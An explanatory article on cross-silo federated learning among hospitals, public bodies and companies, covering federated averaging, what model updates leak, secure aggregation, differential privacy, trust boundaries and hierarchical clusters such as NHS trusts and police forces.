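# Cross-silo federated learning across hospitals and public bodies: trust boundaries, administrative domains and client clusters

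## How organisations train one model without pooling their data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold. The parties exchange changes to the model and keep their data where it is. A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers until the formula's predictions fit the data. Organisations usually copy all the data to one place before training. Hospitals, banks and public authorities often cannot do this because of confidentiality or legal restrictions, and even a single company may be unable to combine data from its branches in different regions.

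The term "federated learning" comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Phones hold messages and photographs that their owners may not want on a company's servers. Organisations soon took an interest too. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of brain tumours. The disease varies so much, and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently, that no single site held enough data to train on. Federated learning let the sites train together without moving all their data to a central location.

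### One round of federated averaging

The parties that hold data are the clients, and the party that combines their work is the aggregator. Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced and still one of the most common, a round goes like this:

1. The aggregator picks the clients for the round and sends them the current parameters. When the clients are organisations, it usually picks all of them.
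2. Each client trains the model for a while on its own records.
3. Each client sends back its update, meaning the change in the parameters (or, equivalently, the changed parameters).
4. The aggregator averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

The rounds stop when the model no longer improves or when the parties reach a limit they set beforehand. In symbols, if client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and arrives at parameters $w^k$, the new model is

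$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k .$$

Suppose three hospitals want to predict how many days a patient will stay, using the simplest possible model, a single parameter $w$ that serves as the prediction for every patient. They measure error as half the squared difference between the prediction and the actual stay. Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope of the average error, and here that slope is $w$ minus the hospital's average stay. With a step size of 0.5, each training step moves $w$ halfway to that average. The aggregator starts every hospital at $w = 3$.

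| Hospital | Patients | Average stay (days) | $w$ after one local step | Update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 3,000 | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 6,000 | 9 | 6.0 | +3.0 | 0.6 |

The aggregator computes (0.1 × 3.5) + (0.3 × 4.5) + (0.6 × 6.0) = 5.3. A plain average would have been about 4.7, because it would have given A's 1,000 patients as much weight as C's 6,000. If the hospitals had pooled all 10,000 records, whose average stay is 7.6 days, one training step from 3 would also have given exactly 5.3. Further rounds give 6.45, then about 7.03, and continue to approach 7.6.

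The match with pooled training is exact because each hospital took one step on all its data. McMahan and colleagues had clients take many steps before reporting, because communication is the main constraint for phones. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a method that reports after every step. In the hospital example the extra steps do no harm, and two local steps bring the average to 6.45 after a single round. With neural networks, averaging can produce a worse model. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images from different random starting points, the average of the two was much worse than either. When the networks shared a starting point, the average was better than both. Federated averaging provides this shared start by sending every client the same model at the beginning of each round.

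Differences between the clients still cause difficulty. The best single prediction for the three hospitals together is 7.6 days, but that is far too long for hospital A, whose patients stay four days.

### Organisations as clients and phones as clients

The distinction between cross-device and cross-silo training comes from the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. In cross-silo training, each client is an organisation, or sometimes one of a company's data centres, and the data it holds is the silo.

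Avent and colleagues put cross-device training at up to ten billion clients and cross-silo training at typically 2 to 100. They expect 5 per cent or more of the phones in a cross-device round to drop out because a battery runs low or a connection fails, whereas organisations are almost always available. A cross-device system uses no client identifiers, and any given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. Each cross-silo client has an identifier, so the aggregator can call on a specific client in every round, and the client can carry information over from one round to the next.

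Identifiable clients can also sign contracts, which Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) discuss in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* when they consider how to divide the benefits of a shared model. When the clients are phones, the server's operator usually sets the terms. Organisations can negotiate the terms and enforce them through binding agreements. They have reason to do so because they may be business competitors, and a company that contributes a lot of good data may improve the model of a rival that contributed little.

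Avent and colleagues present the two settings as important examples and leave room for others with a different mix of features.

### Same facts or same people

The three hospitals record the same fact, length of stay, about different patients. This is called horizontal federation. If all the data were in a single table, with a row for each person and a column for each kind of fact, the hospitals would hold different rows. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes data this way. Its public-health example comes from a prize competition that the British and American governments ran. The organisers divided a synthetic population among health districts. Each district held its own residents' demographic details, social contacts and infection status, and competitors had to train a model to predict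 who would become infected.

In vertical federation, the parties hold different columns of data about the same people. For example, a bank has a customer's transactions and a credit agency has the same customer's credit rating. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023) gives the medical example of linking scans, health records and genomic data that sit in separate silos.

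Vertical federation is harder to build than horizontal federation. Each hospital in the horizontal example can train on its own because its rows are complete. A credit agency that has no transaction data cannot train half a fraud detector to be averaged with the bank's half. The parties must first work out which of their records belong to the same person, preferably without showing each other their customer lists, and then exchange intermediate results during training instead of finished updates. Federated averaging belongs to the horizontal case because averaging a parameter across clients makes sense only if that parameter has the same role in every client's model.

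Real problems can combine the two. In the competition's financial-crime track, a payment network held the transactions, and many banks held the details of their own accounts. A system had to find the right bank for each account before it could link the data.

### What an update can give away

Hospital C sent the aggregator an update of +3.0. The aggregator also has the starting value, 3, and the step size, 0.5, so it can calculate C's average stay. Dividing 3.0 by 0.5 gives 6, and adding the starting value gives an average stay of 9. If C had held only one patient's data, the same calculation would have revealed that patient's stay.

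Real models have far more parameters, and clients usually take many steps, so the calculation can seldom be reversed this exactly. But McMahan and colleagues gave a comparable case in their original paper. If a simple text model has a parameter for every word in the dictionary, someone can tell from the non-zero entries in a phone's update exactly which words the owner typed. They also pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less, but that limit still allows an update to reveal a great deal. Avent and colleagues conclude that basic federated learning has no formal guarantee of privacy.

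So keeping records in place does not by itself make updates harmless, and European and British officials agree. The European Union briefing cautions against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous and asks for a case-by-case technical and legal analysis, though it adds that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations that find such a risk to add other privacy technologies. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in practice, and the amount depends on the model and the data.

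The American standards institute NIST (2025) defines the main attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which alone can be damaging if everyone in the data has a rare disease. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a sensitive characteristic. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers individual records. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the updates, either to make the shared model worse in general or to make it fail on chosen cases.

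### Secure aggregation

The aggregator can compute the new model from two totals, without seeing any individual hospital's update. Each hospital multiplies its update by its number of patients, which gives 500 for A, 4,500 for B and 18,000 for C. Dividing the sum of these products, 23,000, by the total number of patients, 10,000, gives 2.3, the change that takes $w$ from 3 to 5.3.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the aggregator see such a sum but none of the numbers that went into it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, hide each value with random masks that cancel in the sum. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In this example, the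 limit is 100,000 and the random numbers are 71,204 for A and B, 40,551 for A and C, and 88,310 for B and C.

| Hospital | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | + 71,204 + 40,551 | 12,255 |
| B | 4,500 | − 71,204 + 88,310 | 21,606 |
| C | 18,000 | − 40,551 − 88,310 | 89,139 |

The three numbers sent add up to 123,000, which wraps round to 23,000. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out. Each number on its own looks random to the aggregator, and 12,255 is as likely to come from a true value of 500 as from any other. The hospitals can total their patient counts in the same way.

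This simple version fails if a hospital drops out. If C's connection breaks before it sends its number, the numbers from A and B add up to 33,861, which the aggregator cannot use because it still includes the masks they share with C. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing. Each hospital splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and distributes them. In a group of three, any two pieces restore a secret, and a single piece reveals nothing. If C drops out, A and B send the aggregator the pieces they received from C. The aggregator then rebuilds C's masks and removes them, which leaves the correct total for A and B, 5,000.

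The repair creates a new risk: if C was merely slow and its number arrives later, the aggregator can unmask it. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask that it shares with no partner. For each hospital, the others release the pieces that rebuild its shared masks if it dropped out, or its private mask if it stayed, but never both. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through the three-party case and identifies rebuilding masks as the main obstacle to using the protocol with very large numbers of clients. It is much less of a problem with a handful of hospitals.

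The protection depends on assumptions about how the parties behave. If the aggregator is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues requires more than half the participants to finish. If the aggregator may also lie about who dropped out, the threshold rises to two thirds. In every version, the aggregator still sees the sum, which can reveal information about the people whose data contributed to it.

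### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with what a released result can reveal, whether that result is a sum, an update or a finished model. It is a guarantee, which system designers obtain by adding carefully measured random noise, that changing one unit of data hardly changes what comes out. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

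$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much more likely any output can become because of that one unit. At $\varepsilon = 0$, leaving $\delta$ aside, the output is equally likely with or without the unit, so it reveals nothing about the unit. At 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 10 per cent, and at 1 by a factor of 2.7. In membership inference, an attacker who starts with even odds that a certain patient is in the data can become at most 73 per cent sure when $\varepsilon$ is 1. The second number, $\delta$, allows for a chance, usually tiny, that the guarantee fails.

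Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean more noise and usually a less accurate model, so practitioners often settle for large ones. NIST cites the 2020 United States census, which used $\varepsilon = 19.61$. Taken literally, that allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. However, the mathematical bound often describes a worst case, and NIST recommends also testing the trained model empirically. Differential privacy by definition limits membership inference and reconstruction, but not property inference, because a fact about a whole patient population does not depend on any one patient.

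A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit, which Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) call the unit of privacy in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. In federated learning, researchers often define the unit as all the records of one client. That amounts to one person if the client is a phone, but thousands of patients if it is a hospital, in which case the guarantee is called silo-level privacy.

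Hiding a whole hospital takes far more noise than hiding one patient. If no patient stays longer than 30 days, changing one patient's stay can move hospital C's contribution to the sum by at most 15, while replacing all 6,000 of its records can move it by 90,000. The noise has to match the change it is meant to hide. Enough noise to hide a patient would barely affect the total of 23,000, but enough to hide hospital C would obscure it. Avent and colleagues suggest that a guarantee for each individual may be the right one when the clients do not regard one another as a serious threat. Whether the hospital or the aggregator should add the noise also depends on whom the hospitals trust.

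## Silo, administrative domain and trust boundary

Hospital managers deciding whom to trust with an update may well answer "people inside our organisation", where "inside" can refer to at least four boundaries that often run in different places.

- A silo is the data that one client organisation holds.
- An administrative domain is the set of machines, accounts and policies that one authority runs.
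- A legal entity is a person or body that can sign a contract, pay a fine or defend a lawsuit. Health and data-protection statutes add categories of their own.
- A trust boundary is the line beyond which a party no longer relies on others to handle unprotected information properly.

### How the lines come apart

Administration and trust have long been treated as one. *Administrative Domains and Routing Domains* (Hares and Katz, 1989), a proposal for describing how traffic crosses the internet, adopted a definition from the standards body ISO, in which an administrative domain is the equipment that one organisation operates. The definition included an assumption that the parts of a domain share "a significant degree of mutual trust" and treat other domains with suspicion.

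Security engineers have since moved away from that assumption. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) holds that neither owning a device nor finding it on the company network is a reason to trust it, because an attacker who gets past the outer defences can otherwise move around freely. It recommends making "implicit trust zones" as small as possible. An airport departure area is one such zone, since everyone there counts as safe because they passed the same checkpoint.

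The term "trust boundary" also causes confusion. Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modeling, reports in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that some learners got stuck on the word "trust", so he now writes only "boundary". He says people use "boundary" for a location, the policy that should apply there and the system that enforces it. A hospital may have the policy without the system, for example a rule against unapproved training jobs but no software to stop them. One reason to keep "trust" is that it covers privacy, while "security" tends to leave it out, a point Shostack credits to the privacy engineer Kim Wuyts in an earlier post, *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*. Privacy is the main concern when an aggregator follows the protocol but reads whatever it receives.

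A single owner can have several administrative domains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on chemistry problems using four US Department of Energy supercomputers (*Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*). The facilities generally required their own credentials, and some did not accept another institution's credentials for starting a computation or a file transfer.

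A trust boundary can also be much smaller than the administrative domain around it. In *Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents find training partners and negotiate terms for data owners. Each owner trusts a host program on their own computer, including its approval screen and credential store. The agent works for the same owner but holds no passwords or money. It cannot publish or join a task, start training or pay unless the owner approves the step or has approved a limited policy that covers it.

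### A federation of nine sites

A fictional federation has nine sites with equal numbers of patients. Hospital system A has five hospitals, A1 to A5, and system B has three, B1 to B3. The ninth site is a municipal clinic. An outside company hosts and runs the central aggregation server. Because the sites are the same size, each has a weight of 1/9 in the average that produces the shared model. System A therefore has a combined weight of 5/9, system B has 3/9 and the clinic has 1/9.

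| Sites | Silos | Who runs the machines and accounts | Who answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A4 | 4 | System A's central IT department | System A |
| A5 | 1 | A5's own IT staff | System A |
| B1–B3 | 3 | One IT department at B's parent company | Each hospital separately |
| Municipal clinic | 1 | The city's IT department | The city |
| Coordinating server | 0 | The outside company | The outside company |

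System A recently bought A5 and has not yet merged A5's computers with its own. System B keeps its hospitals as three separate companies under one parent. The nine silos therefore belong to five legal entities, and four IT teams run their machines. An administrator at system B's parent can open the records of all three companies. The city's IT staff look after the tax office as well as the clinic, so the clinic's administrative domain is much wider than its silo.

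The trust boundary has no column because it depends on who is relying on whom, and for what. All nine sites rely on the outside company to keep the server running and to average correctly, but none wants it to read individual updates. If system A's hospitals have agreed that the system's research office may see each hospital's update, their trust boundary for updates includes all of system A, even A5, which has separate machines. System B's hospitals have no such agreement. B1 has to rely on the shared IT department, whose staff could read its patient records anyway, but it does not rely on the managers of B2. Similarly, the clinic relies on the city's IT staff but not on the tax office.

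Hares and Katz warned that agreements between several administrations are unlikely to be transitive, and the same applies here. If system A and the clinic each have a contract with the outside company, the clinic still has no promise from system A about what its staff will do with the shared model.

### A server outside every site

*Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes a working federation across three British computing systems. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing operates two of them, Isambard-AI and Isambard 3, and the University of Cambridge operates Zenith. Each system has its own network, job queue and administrative boundary, even the two with the same operator. A system like these can host several silos as separate projects, each with its own users and storage, but in this federation each system hosted only one.

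A federation needs a server that every client can reach from the first round to the last. None of the three sites was well suited to hosting it, because they allocate computing time in limited blocks, at most 24 hours on Isambard-AI, and their compute nodes do not accept outside connections. The team put the server on a small virtual machine in Amazon's London data centres, outside the trust boundary of all three sites.

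The team ran Flower, a framework popular with researchers, inside NVIDIA's FLARE, which issues every participant a certificate. The site and the server used these certificates to verify each other's identity on every connection. The server also accepted traffic only from the known network addresses of the three systems, so a copied certificate would not have worked from elsewhere. The sites opened all the connections, so none had to let outside traffic in.

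Joining the federation did not give anyone access to the sites. People logged in to each facility through its own institution's identity system, and administering the virtual machine required separate credentials.

The server received model updates and control messages but no training data. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that updates carry some information, and they leave adding secure aggregation or differential privacy to later work. The Bristol centre also administered the server, so it could see the update from Cambridge as well as the data on its own two systems, while Cambridge could not see Bristol's updates. This did no harm because the test images were public. For sensitive data, Wright and colleagues say the participating sites should decide who operates the server and who may read what it receives.

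The client software has to stay inside the site's boundary because it holds the site's credentials and starts training on the site's data. In the demonstration, it occupied a compute node for the whole run. Isambard 3, which has no graphics processors, needed about nine minutes in each round for work that the other two machines finished in seconds, so the faster nodes sat idle for nearly 90 per cent of the time. The team had deliberately chosen mismatched machines and does not present the figure as typical.

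Wright and colleagues took permission to use the data as given. Hospitals have to obtain it and then make sure that nobody exceeds it.

### How sites enforce their own rules

Certificates establish who is connecting, but many projects have not checked even that. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* reviewed 89 methods and found that 87 did not authenticate the participating computers.

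A federation needs separate rules for what participants may do after they connect. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) compares admission to a training session with a passport, and an organisation's internal permissions with a staff badge. In its design, an administrator at each organisation signs a token that lists what the holder may do in one session, such as fetching the model or submitting an update. The holder also signs every request with a private key, so a stolen token cannot be used without that key. A gateway checks both signatures, compares the request with the list and records the decision. The check took about a quarter of a millisecond in the paper's tests.

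Companies may insist on stricter terms. *FL-APU* (Stricker, Peregrina Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for energy companies that want to forecast wind and solar power together. Its designers met each company's security officers, who ruled out a virtual private network because it could give an intruder access to the company's own network. The officers also refused to let an outside server send messages that start operations on their machines. The client software therefore has to fetch the settings and the current model from the server at intervals and post its results back.

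In FL-APU, the companies first sign a contract with the service provider and receive logins for a website where they negotiate the data format and training settings. Each device then gets a token, which changes after every training process. The system records who made which decision and which settings produced which model. The website login is the weak point, because anyone who steals it can negotiate as the company. Stricker and colleagues checked the design against a list of 40 tasks, which shows that the design provides for each task but not how well a running system would resist an attack.

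Hospitals also want a say in each training job. In *Fed-BioMed* (2023), a site can require its staff to inspect the training code before it runs. The software computes a fingerprint of the approved code and checks it at every run to prevent anyone from swapping in a different program. The developers say this does not definitively protect against malicious users.

It matters who records a site's approval, as well as who gives it. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) describes a platform with sites in Britain and Thailand, where each site's data access committee decides on each project and jobs reach only the sites that have approved them. In the reported deployment, which used only synthetic data, people with roles at the central hub handled the approvals. The developers have since changed the software so that a platform-wide administrator cannot record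 an approval on a site's behalf.

The most detailed policy system for healthcare is FLA³, which Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) present in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*. They start from the problem that ethics approvals cover one study and run out. If an approval lapses in the middle of training and no software checks, the hospital carries on contributing without permission. In FLA³, a request consists of a hospital $n$, an action $a$ (training or evaluation), a study $\sigma$ and a time $\tau$. The system permits it only if

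$$\tau < \text{end}(\sigma), \quad n \in \text{members}(\sigma), \quad \tau < \text{end}(n, \sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{role}(n) \text{ allows } a .$$

The server allows an action only if the study is still running, the hospital belongs to it, the hospital's membership has not expired, and its role covers the action. The server repeats this test for every hospital in every round and refuses the request if any information is missing. Suppose the municipal clinic's approval ends between rounds 40 and 41. In round 41 the server leaves the clinic out and averages the other eight sites, each with a weight of 1/8. The server also writes a signed record of each decision so that an auditor can detect later changes.

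Zhang and colleagues tested the rules with 47 requests, including 19 designed to evade the policy, for example by omitting information or sending it in the wrong format. All 47 produced the expected decision. The team installed the platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training there still needs approvals. The platform's results on patient data come from a simulation. People also have to write the policies by hand from the regulations and can make mistakes.

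FLA³ authorises requests on the server, so each hospital relies on the server's operator to reject requests that the hospital's own approvals do not cover. According to NVFLARE's documentation, each organisation using that system writes its own authorisation policy and enforces it on its own client machines (*Identity Security*), and a site can set privacy rules for the results that leave it (*Site Policy Management*). Zhang and colleagues object that NVFLARE's permissions do not expire automatically when an approval does. A hospital could reasonably want to enforce its own policy and check expiry dates on its own machines, and it may also want its own log. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes a platform that records every training run at the hospital and the patients whose data the run requested.

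### What an authorised update still reveals

These controls govern who may act, for which study and until when, but they do not limit what an authorised update reveals. In the earlier example, the aggregator could work out hospital C's average stay from its update. A valid certificate, a current ethics approval and a signed log entry for the round would not have prevented this.

Fenoglio and Treleaven place the privacy of updates outside the scope of their gateway. Zhang and colleagues intend FLA³ to work alongside secure aggregation and differential privacy but have not tested the combination. They also note that a hospital with valid credentials can still send a corrupted update. Stricker and colleagues say that clients should not trust the server even when a contract binds all the parties, so their design uses encryption that lets the server combine updates without reading them.

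An access policy can reduce the leakage by restricting how training happens. In an example from *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025), a hospital permits federated averaging but forbids the method in which clients send an update after every step, because longer local training makes its data harder to reconstruct. The hospital also requires at least one other data provider to take part. If only one other joins, each of the two can subtract its own update from the total to obtain the other's, even if secure aggregation hides both updates from the server.

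## Why hospital systems, municipal departments and factory groups form clusters

The recipient of an update can learn something from it despite access policies, so a site may prefer to send its updates to a neighbour it already relies on. *Advances in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) gives the example of small clinics that trust a large local hospital but not a central server. The hospital averages the clinics' updates and sends only the average to a central aggregator, which combines it with the averages of other groups. In this arrangement, called hierarchical federated learning, the hospital acts as a regional aggregator and the clinics that report to it form a cluster.

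Aggregating within a cluster first need not change the model. In the length-of-stay example, three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients reached parameters of 3.5, 4.5 and 6.0. If the two smaller hospitals form a cluster, their regional aggregator computes (0.25 × 3.5) + (0.75 × 4.5) = 4.25 and sends this figure to the central aggregator with the combined count of 4,000 patients. The central aggregator then computes (0.4 × 4.25) + (0.6 × 6.0) = 5.3, the same result as averaging all three hospitals directly, without receiving either small hospital's update.

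### The argument for organisational clusters

An organisational cluster consists of clients that share an owner, an administration, a regulator or a coordinator. The argument for giving such a group its own aggregator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The members have the same owner or answer to the same authority.
2. They therefore have IT, contracts and rules in common.
3. This makes it cheaper to join and reduces the fear that someone will misuse an update.
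4. So one regional aggregator can safely serve them all.

In *Enhancing Privacy via Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Wainakh, Grube and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument. They expected neighbouring layers of a hierarchy to have a better basis for trust and accountability than users have with a single remote server.

Hospitals in the same system share an owner less often than the term "hospital system" suggests. *Organizational influences on healthcare system adoption* counts providers as a system if they are connected by either ownership or a contract. An affiliate under contract may be free to refuse a project that a subsidiary would have to accept. An owner may also want to keep parts of its own organisation separate from each other. In *MYSTIKO* (2020), a design for private federated training through the cloud, even a confidential project within a company can be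 a separate client.

Hospitals with the same owner do not necessarily share IT systems either. Holmgren and Adler-Milstein followed 88 American hospitals that other systems bought between 2012 and 2014. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Is the Link Between Hospital Mergers and EHR Consolidation Overstated?*, 18 already used the new owner's main vendor of electronic records, 31 had switched to it by 2016, and 39 had not. Hospital A5 in the fictional federation, which system A has bought but not yet connected, is therefore an ordinary case. These figures are a decade old, and some of the 39 may have switched since. Using the same vendor does not guarantee matching data. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* points out that laboratory results can have different units and formats even within one healthcare network.

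Hospitals can also share IT before they share an owner. According to *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals*, two university hospitals in Amsterdam, 12 kilometres apart and formerly competitors, used the same record system from 2016 and merged in June 2018. Their departments then began a gradual, long-term integration.

There is better support for the claim that existing ties make it easier to join a project. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. All of them reported working within established relationships under legal contracts. One, from a financial organisation, had found it easier to match data fields internally, for example when one party writes "address" and another "location", and expected this to be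 much harder with outsiders, but had not tried it. Each organisation's legal team also has to approve a project, so a group with one legal team needs fewer approvals.

A group may also be able to reuse its security checks. For the Thai site in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, an outside contractor reviewed the installation under the security clearance of a subsidiary of the hospital network. The network could presumably apply the same clearance at its other hospitals, although each site would still decide on each project. Once a site has joined the FLIP platform, the only engineering work for a new project is writing one database query and uploading the application.

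Familiarity does less to reduce the fear of misuse, because colleagues may have more use for an update than strangers do. A head office that divides beds and money among its hospitals has an obvious reason to care about a hospital's average length of stay, while an outside company that runs a server has little. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem among police forces, where an agency may let a regional hub process its update but not want a neighbouring agency to learn which operations it is running.

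Lower costs and fewer worries can explain why a group accepts an aggregator, but they do not limit what it can learn. Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Privacy*, say that "naturally occurring" clusters have trust built in. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, more carefully list trust in the regional aggregator as one of their assumptions.

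Organisational groups have one advantage over groups of equals because they already have a hierarchy. A hospital system has a head office, so a regional aggregator need not create a new centre of power. The FLIP developers concede that a central hub gives one institution a privileged role and creates a single point of failure, but they add that avoiding a privileged coordinator matters most when the participants have no established hierarchy.

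### Four hospital trusts in London

North West London has four acute NHS trusts, the public bodies that run its general hospitals. Together they manage 12 hospitals and serve 2.2 million people, according to London North West University Healthcare's *Acute NHS trusts in north west London commit to shared vision*. They began collaborating formally in April 2022 and became a single Acute Provider Group on 1 April 2026. The group's structure fits the description of an organisational cluster well, although its purpose is to speed up shared decisions and make better use of resources, and federated training would be a by-product.

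| Matter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Legal form | Four separate organisations |
| Overall accountability | One group chief executive for all four |
| Board | One chair and a board in common |
| Daily running of services | Each trust's own chief executive and leadership team |
| Patient records | One record system across all 12 hospitals |
| Operational data | One platform, which every trust must use |
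| Performance ranking | NHS England, which ranks each trust separately |

The first four rows come from announcements by two member trusts, The Hillingdon Hospitals' *North West London Acute Provider Group* (2026) and Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *North West London Acute Provider Group formally established* (2026).

The shared IT took deliberate effort. Two trusts moved to the record system that the other two already had, and Horton (2024), in *North West London ICS goes live on Oracle Health Electronic Health Record*, reported that all four were using it by March 2024. Swindells (2023), in *Delivering digital transformation across the North West London Acute Provider Collaborative*, wrote that under the board's policy for other software, the first trust that needs to replace a system chooses for all four, and the rest adopt its choice when their own systems are due for replacement.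 The board also decided that sharing data through the common platform was "not optional". Swindells reported no resistance, but he was not a neutral source because he chaired all four trusts.

Each trust still has its own interests. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* ranks every trust against its peers. The top performers may gain additional freedoms, and trusts with persistently low performance face prompt intervention. In April 2026, three of the four London trusts were in the top segment and one was in the second. Managers of the trust in the second segment might reasonably worry about an update that revealed how long their patients stay, even if only the group's own office saw it. The trusts also still make some decisions separately. HTN's *North West London Acute Provider Collaborative on EPR, ambient voice, FDP* reports that all four approved the business case for the new corporate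 systems the group planned.

A group this close may not need a regional aggregator. If the trusts had permission to train a model on their common platform, they could pool their records there and join a wider federation as one client. However, permission to use shared data for patient care and planning does not automatically cover training a model, so the trusts might have to remain four silos on one platform. A regional aggregator is most useful to organisations that will share updates with one another but cannot or will not pool their records.

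### City departments and police forces

A city's departments have a single owner and often share an IT department, but their data rarely suits federated averaging. Suppose a city wants to predict which households are about to lose their homes. The housing office records who is behind with the rent, the tax office records incomes, and the municipal clinic records who is ill. These departments hold different facts about the same residents, so the city needs vertical federation, which requires matching each resident's records across departments.

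Federated averaging would work among the housing offices of several cities because they record similar facts about different residents. But these offices have different owners, different IT departments and perhaps different rules, so they lack the common authority that the argument for organisational clusters starts from.

Departments of the same city, such as a tax office and a clinic, have less reason to compete. One of the people interviewed by Kuo and colleagues expected fewer conflicts of interest in vertical federation because the parties work in different fields. But the city may have deliberately separated the two departments so that patients can speak freely without worrying about their taxes. Matching their records, even in encrypted form, creates the connection that the separation was meant to prevent. The city's IT department is the obvious candidate for aggregator, but it already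 runs both departments' machines, and the new role would give it another way to combine their data.

These points about city departments are inferences from how the two kinds of federation work. The four interviewees who represented client organisations in the study by Kuo and colleagues came from healthcare and finance, so the study has no direct evidence on city departments.

Police forces provide a more detailed public-sector example, though their data is horizontal, meaning each agency holds the same kind of evidence about different cases. Withanage and colleagues, one of whom works for a German state police authority, propose three layers. Local agencies keep the evidence and train on it, a state or regional body combines their updates, and a national or international body combines the regional results. The members of a region belong to one jurisdiction, and local agencies are often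 subordinate to the regional hub. An agency may lack the legal power to contribute, so goodwill and contracts are not enough to form this cluster.

Here the regional body must decide which updates can leave its jurisdiction, a job that a head office usually doesn't have. German agencies may hold cases whose material must not influence a model that other jurisdictions receive. In a federation with a single shared model, an agency can comply only by leaving those cases out of training, which also deprives its neighbours within the jurisdiction of the benefit. In the proposed design, the agency trains one update on its unrestricted cases and another on its restricted cases, and labels each. The regional hub uses both for the regional model but forwards only the unrestricted one. Withanage and colleagues assign the forwarding decision to the regional hub because it has the legal authority and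 can record every decision in one place.

They tested the idea on public malware data, with four simulated agencies in two regions. Two of the eight malware families were restricted, and only the two agencies in one region held samples of them. The hub blocked every restricted update at the regional border. At those two agencies, the shared model correctly identified 93 per cent of the restricted samples. It identified none when the restricted families were left out of training, as expected, because a model cannot recognise a family it has never seen. A federation that ignored the restriction did 4.4 percentage points better, which is a more informative comparison. The hub also relies on the agencies' labels and cannot detect a case that an agency has labelled wrongly.

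### Factories, suppliers and rivals

The argument is easiest to make, at least in theory, for factories with one owner. Suppose a company has several plants that make the same part on the same model of machine, and it wants to predict when a bearing will fail. Each plant records the same measurements from different machines, so federated averaging applies. The owner also receives all the savings, whichever plant they occur in.

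If preparing one plant's data costs €12,000, and the better model saves that plant €10,000 and a second plant €8,000, the first plant loses €2,000 but the two plants together gain €6,000.

| Relationship between the plants | What the first plant's owner gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Same owner | 10,000 + 8,000 − 12,000 = +€6,000 |
| Unrelated owners | 10,000 − 12,000 = −€2,000 |
| Rival owners, where the rival takes €5,000 of the first owner's profit | 10,000 − 12,000 − 5,000 = −€7,000 |

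The project is worth doing for the two plants together, but only a common owner has reason to start it without being paid. An unrelated company would need at least €2,000 from the other plant, and a rival would need at least €7,000.

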